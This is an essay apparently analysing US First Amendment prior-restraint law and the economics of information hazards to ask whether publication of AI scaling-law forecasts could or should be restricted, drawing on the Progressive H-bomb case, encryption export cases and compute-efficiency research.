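Any such law would have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. They accept punishment after publication more readily, because by then the public has read the work and a jury can examine the harm it did, whereas a judge deciding whether to stop publication has to predict the harm.

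### From troopships to the Pentagon Papers

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which the casebook chapter *Prior Restraint of Expression* reprints. During Prohibition, *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis ran antisemitic articles accusing the mayor and the police chief of taking orders from gangsters. A Minnesota statute let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, and a state court barred the publisher, J. M. Near, from printing future issues. The Supreme Court overturned that order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraints, and that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel. He allowed a few exceptions, such as obscenity and incitement to violence. He also said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing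 dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

Judges considering whether the government may forbid publication have repeatedly cited the example of a troopship's sailing date. An enemy who learns the date can send a submarine to attack the ship within days, and nobody can undo the harm.

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint. Each of the six justices in the majority also wrote a separate opinion, and their reasons differed.

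Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment barred all injunctions against the press. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship already at sea. He objected that the government had argued throughout about what "could" or "might" happen. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Lawyers usually quote Stewart's sentence as the test. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) credits it to the Court as a whole, though it had only two votes.

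White and Thurgood Marshall also relied on the absence of any statute authorising such an injunction. Marshall pointed out that in 1917 Congress had refused to let the President ban publication of defence information by proclamation. White thought a statute might change the answer, and said he would readily uphold criminal convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction.

No statute authorises an injunction against publishing AI forecasts. If the government sued to stop someone from publishing a scaling law, it would first face White's and Marshall's objection that Congress had not authorised the injunction, and only then the question of harm. The Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions, and the government relied on it to seek one in 1979.

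### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on assignment for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Zhang and Henderson describe in *AI "Born Secret"?* how he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent his draft to the Department and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine told them it would publish unless a court intervened. The government sued the next day.

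The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information. The government conceded that some of it was public, but claimed that the danger came from combining concepts that nobody had published together. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted the government's account. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were absent from the public record, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in print. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions, recognising which facts mattered and guessing well. He compared this to the physicist G. I. Taylor's calculation of the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.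 In Warren's view, the law could treat as secret a fact that a capable person had extracted from public material but that was not obvious to other readers.

Warren worried that the article might let a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and "move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon". He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. Twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had one. But even a simple idea can be a great help to someone who has missed it. Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

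The Act required the magazine to have "reason to believe" that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign country. Warren found that it did, but barely discussed what the editors believed. Zhang and Henderson read him as assuming intent once he had found the information harmful. Officials had also told the editors twice in early March that publication would injure the country. If such a warning is enough, the government can create the "reason to believe" simply by warning the publisher.

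Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they described past events, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute had covered them. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He seems to have been persuaded by the unequal risks of a mistake. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime. After proposing that five mediators try to settle the dispute, he issued a preliminary injunction in late March, knowing it might be the first of its kind in American history.

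The judge's reasoning is weakest on probability. Through most of the opinion he writes that publication "could" help a country move faster, but in the last of his findings he writes that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which is close to Stewart's wording. He doesn't explain how the possibility became a certainty, and Brennan had rejected this kind of conjecture. The argument from unequal risks also has no obvious limit. If a possible catastrophe always outweighs a certain loss of speech, the government needs only to describe a large enough catastrophe. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone can use the same argument against almost any paper on training.

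### How the case ended

While the magazine appealed, the secret repeatedly appeared elsewhere. According to affidavits quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic concept took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979) that Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, had spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons without any contact with *The Progressive*. Knoll's lawyers submitted the article in evidence, but the court's order prevented him from telling listeners whether it was accurate.

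In September 1979 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter on the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and Berkeley's student newspaper the next day, but did not rule out prosecuting violations of the court orders. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

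The appeal court had nothing left to decide once the information was in print and the government had dropped its request. Warren's decision binds no other court. It was also preliminary, so he needed to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and no trial followed. Mark and Scher note that the born-secret rule has gone almost unchallenged since then, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

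The government had a chance to block publication only because the editors asked it to check the draft. Justice White observed in 1971 that publication normally happens before officials have any opportunity to stop it.

### Technical data and source code

Later disputes over technical speech have mostly concerned export licences. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), an American company had sent technical data on military items abroad without a licence. Judge Ely records that the trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody. The appeal court upheld the export law but read it to cover only data directly and significantly related to specific items on the government's munitions list. If the data also had civilian uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended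 a military use. The court ordered a new trial on that basis.

In 1981, Justice Department lawyers used *Edler* to distinguish data that an exporter supplies while helping a foreign firm acquire or use a technology from other kinds of communication. According to a later department memorandum, they were far more worried about rules broad enough to catch a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home. According to the department's summary, they concluded that a licensing system would probably be constitutional only for exports likely to cause grave harm under the 1971 test, but that the government could punish a much wider range of disclosures afterwards. On that view, officials could require a licence from a company that sells its scaling law to a foreign developer and helps apply it, but they would have much more trouble requiring one for a conference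 talk on the same formula.

Exporters can be convicted even if the information they export is publicly available. In *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III* (Norris, 1989), the same appeal court upheld the convictions of a man who sold technical data on aircraft. He argued that anyone could have obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the judges held that the government could still restrict their export.

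The cases closest to a ban on publishing a formula are about encryption. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper with equations and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export both the code and the paper, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. Because the rules counted posting code on the internet as an export, they also restricted publication within the United States.

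Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. She had "no doubt" that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. She answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has a small functional element.

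She held only that the licensing rules failed because they gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required since 1965: a short fixed deadline, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove the case. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. A scheme that fixed these faults might have survived. In dissent, Judge Nelson thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain it want to hide their messages, not discuss the code.

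The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the court withdrew it so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled on the question.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) reached a similar conclusion and still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, could export his printed textbook on computers and the law without a licence, but he needed one to export the encryption programs that went with it. The trial judge ruled against him because the code performed a function. The appeal court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. In a passage that Mark and Scher quote, it added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons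 for regulating it.

Governments have had more success in court when a file makes a dangerous object easy to produce. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, challenged a State Department demand that it seek approval before posting files for making guns with 3D printers. A federal judge refused in 2015 to suspend the demand, and the appeals court agreed because of the risk to national security, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. Mark and Scher count the case among those in which courts upheld restrictions on software. That somewhat overstates the rulings, since the courts only declined to suspend the demand before the case was decided. The case still suggests that judges hesitate to allow publication that can't be undone.

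### Employees who sign agreements

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon. When he joined the agency, he had signed an agreement not to publish anything about it without prior approval. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still took away his profits and upheld an order that he submit future writing for review. His duty came from his position of trust and the agreement he had signed, so the government did not need to prove that any particular fact was dangerous, and a newspaper that had worked out the same facts would have had no such duty to the CIA.

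The justices in the Pentagon Papers case distinguished forbidding publication from disciplining employees who disclose information. Justice Marshall observed that nobody was disputing the President's power to discipline them.

*Snepp* does not apply directly to an AI company's staff, who owe their duties to a private employer. The employer can choose whether to sue a former researcher who reveals the constants of a scaling law. White made a related point about copyright in 1971, that a court can stop a newspaper from printing someone else's work because a private owner is enforcing a private right. The government would have a claim of its own only if researchers signed an agreement with it, for instance as a condition of a security clearance for a defence contract.

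### Nuclear secrets in a chatbot's answers

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models because of the information they can produce about nuclear weapons, not because of how developers build them. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that an author can create Restricted Data by combining public facts. Zhang and Henderson extend this argument to AI models. On that reasoning, a chatbot that produced workable instructions for a nuclear weapon might be communicating Restricted Data even if its developer had never handled a nuclear secret.

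In their analysis, what would be secret depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would count as Restricted Data. If a company plans to release the weights, anyone could remove the filters after release and retrieve the information, so the weights, or the part that encodes the information, might have been secret since training. The company might not know this before release and could not recall the model afterwards.

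Zhang and Henderson also think that a developer's warnings could show that it had reason to believe its model would do harm. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to models posing real nuclear, biological and chemical risks. A year later, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company and government nuclear experts had built a tool to distinguish questions about reactors from attempts to learn weapons secrets. Such a filter would help a company argue that it had tried to prevent disclosure, but it would also prove that the company knew of the danger.

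Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that developers would be liable, but one preliminary ruling that binds no other court is weak support for that view. They have a stronger case for federal thresholds and a clear procedure for testing models before release, because small developers can't rely on informal conversations with officials. The Act may also displace state laws on the same danger, such as parts of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information will remain the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

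None of this makes a scaling forecast secret, because a formula predicting that a model of a certain size will be able to help design a bomb contains no information about how a bomb works.

### The University and Loss-trend cases in court

A published loss trend is clearly speech, and a government lawyer would struggle to name any harm from it. Like the Pentagon Papers, it records the past. Justice Douglas wrote of those papers, "It is all history, not future events". Judge Warren's view that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details would not help the government either, because the losses are evidence in the debate over pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up.

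An outsider could, however, fit a rough scaling law entirely from public material by pairing OpenAI's published losses with independent estimates of training compute. The government could then claim that the combination was a new secret, as it could with what Morland pieced together from his interviews. But Warren relied on his finding that Morland's article contained concepts missing from the public record. The idea that loss falls predictably with compute has been in print since 2020, and the outsider would add only numbers with large errors.

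The academic's formula in the University case is also speech, and it has a stronger claim to protection than source code did. Even Nelson's objection fails here, because a scaling law doesn't run on a machine or build anything. Someone has to read it and decide what to train. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research and to treat classifying it as what they call a classic prior restraint. That restraint would have to meet Stewart's test even if the procedure was good.

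Working alone would not give the academic a defence under a rule modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The court blocked Morland's article even though he had no official documents either. Independent work matters much more to the question of harm, because a rival can download the same small models and fit its own curve. An order against one author would therefore delay the rival very little. Marshall cited an old principle that courts do not issue injunctions that would achieve nothing, and Hansen's letter showed how quickly an injunction can become useless.

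### The Laboratory case in court

A company's unpublished scaling law, fitted to its largest runs, is speech too, though Mark and Scher think commercial research may get weaker protection than academic work. The company has little wish to publish it, so a dispute would more likely start with an employee who leaks the law's constants to a newspaper. The employee signed an agreement and can face a lawsuit whether or not the leak did any damage. Congress could add criminal penalties. The government would need both a statute and proof of harm to stop the newspaper, which signed no agreement, from printing the constants.

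If Congress held hearings on the danger and then passed a narrow statute, limited to unpublished scaling laws fitted to the largest training runs, the government could argue that White's main objection no longer applied. It could add that only a handful of people know the constants in those laws, that no public debate depends on them, and that they would save a rival months of experiments. As in 1979, a judge could lift an injunction later but could not undo publication. The government might also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training and advice for designated terrorist groups without proof that any attack was near. However, that case concerned help given directly to named organisations, not publication to the general public.

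The publisher would answer that the harm is several steps away. A rival would need enough chips to use the forecast and a training recipe close enough for the constants to apply. It would then have to train the model and do something dangerous with it. Each step takes time and depends on somebody's decision, whereas a submarine captain who knows a sailing date needs little else. Warren did accept a gain in speed alone as "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage, but his case concerned a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying some AI research, concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The argument that others could work out the forecast themselves helps this publisher less than it helps the academic, because few companies can afford to repeat the runs. Those few, however, can also learn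 from their own runs.

On present evidence, the publisher should win. To win, the government would have to show a judge which rival would use the constants and how much time that rival would save.

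## How much a forecast helps a rival

How much time a rival would save matters outside the courtroom too. Whatever legal form a control on scaling forecasts takes, the argument for it has three premises:

1. A scaling forecast speeds up a rival's progress.
2. Restricting the forecast would delay that rival.
3. The delay is worth more than what oversight and science would lose.

All three have to be true. For instance, if a rival could fit an equally good formula in a week, restricting the forecast would barely delay that rival, even if the forecast were useful. The rival could be a competing company, a foreign government or, for people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, any developer.

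### Data, ideas and attention

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, a well-prepared physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may work out the rest alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public, which saves an adversary from searching for them.

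In the Laboratory case the constants would be a data hazard, since they are exact, secret and short enough to memorise. The idea behind them, that loss falls predictably as compute grows, has been public since 2020, but outsiders don't know whether the trend still holds for the largest unreleased models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) repeats a saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. In the Loss-trend case, OpenAI's chart contains nothing a rival can copy, but it reveals a little of this kind of secret by showing that the loss was still falling, and lately falling faster.

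A legal control could itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Foreign intelligence services would likewise learn which files to look for if a statute made certain scaling laws secret.

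Calling a forecast an information hazard does not settle whether to restrict it. Bostrom catalogued harms but deliberately did not assess how serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowing.

### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In 2019, OpenAI had held back its largest GPT-2 models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics argued for openness by analogy with computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that vendors can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the argument works for software because a vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Nuclear knowledge is different because a centrifuge design, for example, helps a country enrich uranium but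 doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe concede in a footnote that some basic facts about nuclear weapons, such as the size of the explosion, help defenders. A scaling forecast is more like these facts than like a centrifuge design, because it describes future models but leaves out most of how to build them. A regulator who expects much stronger models next year can prepare tests for them, although loss is only weakly linked to particular abilities, which limits how specific the tests can be.

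Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps those in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Small developers and start-ups are in that zone for the academic's formula. For the company's law in the Laboratory case, the zone includes anyone who has bought many chips but has little experience of large training runs, such as a new state-backed project. The established leaders are outside the zone because they have their own laws.

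Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and tell researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide. If every academic stopped publishing scaling laws, small developers would waste more money, but a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations would hardly be affected.

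Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples were cloned voices and machine-written disinformation, which attackers can use directly. Turning a forecast into an attack takes several more steps, so their conclusion applies only weakly to forecasts.

### What a forecast saves a builder

A training recipe lets a developer build a better model with the same compute, whereas a forecast helps the developer decide how to allocate that compute. A forecast also gives engineers an expected training curve to compare a run against, so they can stop a faulty run before it uses up its compute.

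The table uses the 2022 formula to show how many times as much compute a developer needs to reach the same loss if its model is not the best size for its budget. The ratios are the same at every budget.

| Error in model size | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times |
| Twice too large or too small | About 1.16 times |
| Four times too large or too small | About 1.8 times |
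| Ten times too large or too small | 4.3 to 4.9 times |

Choosing the wrong model size wastes a lot of compute only when the error is large. If Chinchilla's true best size lay anywhere between 40 and 70 billion parameters, the range that the 2022 paper's methods suggested, choosing the wrong end would have required at most about 10 per cent more compute.

A rival who knows only the rule of 20 tokens per parameter also does fairly well. According to the 2022 formula, following the rule at Chinchilla's compute budget takes about 20 per cent more compute than using the best ratio of text to parameters. That ratio rises slowly as budgets grow, and at 10^26 operations the extra compute reaches about 36 per cent. These figures assume that the formula holds far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, which is doubtful, but they roughly indicate how much compute the rival would save by knowing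 the exact constants.

A developer with enough hardware for a large training run can make its own forecast from small runs instead of relying on a rule of thumb. Even 50 small runs like those behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast would use no more than half a per cent of the compute for the final run. It is harder to develop a training recipe that behaves predictably at every scale, and leaked constants from another developer's forecast don't provide one. A rival with a different recipe also can't use those constants to check whether its own run is going wrong.

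A leaked scaling law could still give a rival the confidence to scale up. In the 2022 formula, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor. Evidence that this rate continues well beyond published runs would help a rival persuade investors or a finance ministry to pay for a larger cluster. But if the law showed that the leader's losses were flattening, the leak would keep the rival from buying hardware it did not need, and so slow the scaling that the control was meant to prevent.

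### Turning compute into time

To estimate how much time a rival would save, one needs to know how quickly developers ordinarily learn to do more with the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

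Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama models within each of three generations, because all the models in a generation were built with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

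That sixfold rate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50. The method also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

At the central rate, ordinary progress makes up for a 20 per cent waste of compute in about five weeks and a 36 per cent waste in about nine. If efficiency only tripled each year, this would take about nine and fifteen weeks. The constants would therefore save roughly that much time for a rival that had only the rule of thumb. A rival that can fit its own law would save less, perhaps the few weeks its staff would have spent on the small runs.

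Recipes and data help a rival far more than a forecast does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newer data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes were worth 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and if they multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than doubling each year.

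This is much slower than the sixfold rate, but Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with tiny budgets and public methods. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a comparison at a small fixed budget cannot show.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come closest to separating the value of a scaling law from that of a recipe. They trained small models of several designs and extrapolated the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the budget of a typical notable model in 2023. Switching from the LSTM, an older text-processing network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Replacing the 2020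 scaling law with the corrected 2022 one cut it by a factor of 3.7, which matches Patel and Han's figure only by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, the better scaling law accounts for about a sixth of all the progress they could explain.

The 352 figure is extrapolated far beyond the models it is based on, which have at most 29 million parameters, so small changes in the slope would alter it greatly. Still, even a large error would not close the gap between 352 and 3.7. The 3.7 was also a one-time gain from correcting a law that was badly wrong, and a rival today starts from the corrected version.

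Companies seem to have valuable know-how that others lack. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14 to 34 per cent of the differences in performance among models to the company that built them, and only 3 to 10 per cent to progress shared by the whole industry. The company effect could come from data, recipes, good engineers or forecasts, so it doesn't show how much a leaked formula alone would help a rival.

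### When a forecast reveals a recipe

A leaked forecast would help a rival much more if it compared methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They point out that an important method may show only a modest gain in small experiments, so a developer with few chips can have trouble recognising it. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem in reinforcement learning.

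Suppose the company in the Laboratory case has two scaling laws, one for its old recipe and one for a new recipe that performs worse in small runs but better above 10^25 operations. If someone leaked both curves and named the methods, a rival would learn which method to pursue without paying for the large runs that revealed its advantage. That could save the rival months, and even a short description of the method might be enough for a skilled team to start work.

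The valuable part of this leak is an algorithmic insight, meaning know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train. The curves show that the insight is worth having. A law that protected the method itself would cover most of the danger. If the law covered only the constants, an employee would still be free to tell a rival which method worked best.

### Proposals to protect insights

Those who want the law or the state to protect AI know-how mostly mean insights of this kind. Some advocates of a government-led American AI project argue that China would gain as much from stealing the leading laboratories' secrets as from having a cluster of chips at least ten times larger. At the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress. The secrets these advocates have in mind are new training methods, especially ways to keep improving models when good text runs short,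 and they mention the 2022 scaling law only as an example of what was already public.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose such a project because they think it would start an arms race and could end in human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI. But they too want to protect algorithmic secrets, and they say governments and developers may need to restrict what researchers can publish. They call for research into the legal precedents, including the born-secret doctrine, the Invention Secrecy Act, prior restraint and export controls. Their plans for a halt would use scaling laws and forecasts to help governments decide which computers to monitor.

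In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance team went further (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Article VIII also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training methods or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task). An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the banned research. The draft cites Restricted Data as a precedent.

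The reasoning behind Article VIII is that a limit on compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what once took 2.7 × 10^25, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. A single discovery could bring years of such progress at once, with little warning.

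Article VIII does not mention scaling forecasts. It might cover a new scaling law that, like the 2022 law, showed developers how to reach the same result with a quarter of the compute. A formula that only predicted a planned model's loss would not be covered, because it would not reduce the compute anyone needs. An academic could train the small models in the University case without permission if each run stayed below 10^22 operations, but might not be allowed to publish a formula that turned out to save a lot of compute.

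Scher and Barnett worked on both MIRI documents, which come from the same small group, so the two are closer to one view than two. The advocates of a national project want the opposite outcome, but they also target training methods. None of them offers much support for treating a forecast as dangerous in itself, and their own arguments depend on public forecasts. For example, Scher and colleagues needed published estimates of how fast efficiency improves to say how soon a compute threshold would become useless.

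### Rivals without chips

One objection to controlling forecasts is that a rival can't use a forecast without the hardware to act on it. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues support this objection, because they suggest that a developer with few chips gets less from the same insight. They estimate that all the progress since the LSTM may be worth only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations, compared with more than 3,000-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

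A supporter of controls can reply that the rivals who matter have chips. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues put the ten most capable models, from several companies, within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the leaders advance 0.55 units a year, which is a gap of four or five months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even the five to nine weeks calculated above would be a noticeable share of such a short lead.

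However, companies that close to the front are also the most able to fit their own laws, so they would probably save much less than nine weeks. The rivals who would save the most time are further behind and would need longer to use what they learned. Controlling forecasts would matter mainly for a developer in between, with plenty of hardware and little experience. Such a developer might manage only one very large run a year, and a mistake in planning it would set the developer back by far more than a few weeks. This is the strongest argument that a forecast speeds up a rival, and it applies only to the Laboratory case.

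### Racing and warning

A forecast could also speed up a rival by frightening it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that test results shared before a model's release could tip off competitors, who might then rush their own models out and spend less time on safety. A published loss trend could have the same effect. A company that sees OpenAI's model losses falling faster may decide that pausing is too risky, even if nothing in the trend helps the company train its own models.

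Legislators and the public can take the same chart as a warning that they have less time than they thought. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what each audience already knew. Leading developers have their own training runs, hire from one another, and can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out. Legislators have few such sources, so they probably learn more from publication than developers do. That is a reason to expect the warning to outweigh the provocation in the Loss-trend case, though the evidence on both sides is mostly argument and analogy.

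Secrecy can also provoke a race. Barnett and Scher expect that an American national project would alarm other countries and could spur China to compete. They also suggest that governments watch for AI experts who stop publishing, as a sign of a hidden programme. A country that suddenly classified its scaling laws would send that signal about its whole industry, and rivals who could no longer see the real trend might assume the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to increase secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

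## Whether a forecast can be kept secret

Restricting a forecast delays a rival only if the rival has no other way to get it. Someone may leak it, outsiders may infer it from what a company does or publishes, or another group may work it out independently. The Soviet Union learned in all three ways that an atomic bomb was feasible, while Britain and the United States kept their research secret.

### Leaks, silence and rediscovery in wartime Moscow

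The historian David Holloway describes two of these routes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*. By 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain, to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. They concluded that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had used the same paper for a secret memorandum. A British committee followed up the memorandum and in July 1941 estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. Zeldovich and Khariton had not seen the memorandum or the committee's estimate.

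The committee's report reached Moscow through a spy that October. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and with the German army approaching the city, nobody acted on the report.

Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on uranium fission, a gap the Linda Hall Library puts at two years. Gregory Breit's censorship committee was responsible for much of it. Flyorov concluded that foreign governments had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb, and in 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists, officials and Stalin. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science, later recalled the letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a Soviet programme. Holloway gives more weight to intelligence.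 In his account, a report about German work on a bomb reached Stalin, who signed an order on 28 September 1942 to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Flyorov inferred from a gap in published fission research that a secret existed, but he could not learn from the gap how to build anything. If OpenAI stopped publishing its pretraining losses after reporting them for 13 models, it would leave a similar gap. Rivals would not learn the next loss, but they might guess that it was important.

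None of these discoveries led quickly to a bomb. The Soviet project stayed small until after Hiroshima, and in August 1945 its leaders still did not know where to get enough uranium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

### Scaling laws rediscovered in the open

Researchers can rediscover a scaling law while working on a different question. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. As a baseline, the researchers trained ordinary language models at several fixed compute budgets and found the same kind of power laws as the 2020 and 2022 papers.

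Other open work from 2026 extends the 2022 law to conditions it left out:

- *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) covers models that use only some of their parameters for each token.
- *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the compute spent when a trained model produces several answers to the same question.
- *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers developers who are running out of fresh text, by converting each token derived from existing data into an equivalent amount of new data.
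- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies training on the same text several times, and gives the settings needed to reproduce every figure.

Closed laboratories may have had similar laws years earlier. These papers show only that an order against one academic in the University case would leave many others working on the same problem.

Outsiders can also recover a law from a published chart. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, took a figure from DeepMind's 2022 paper that showed each training run as a coloured dot. They read each dot's position and converted its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 240 of the more than 400 runs, and they fitted the formula again:

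L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

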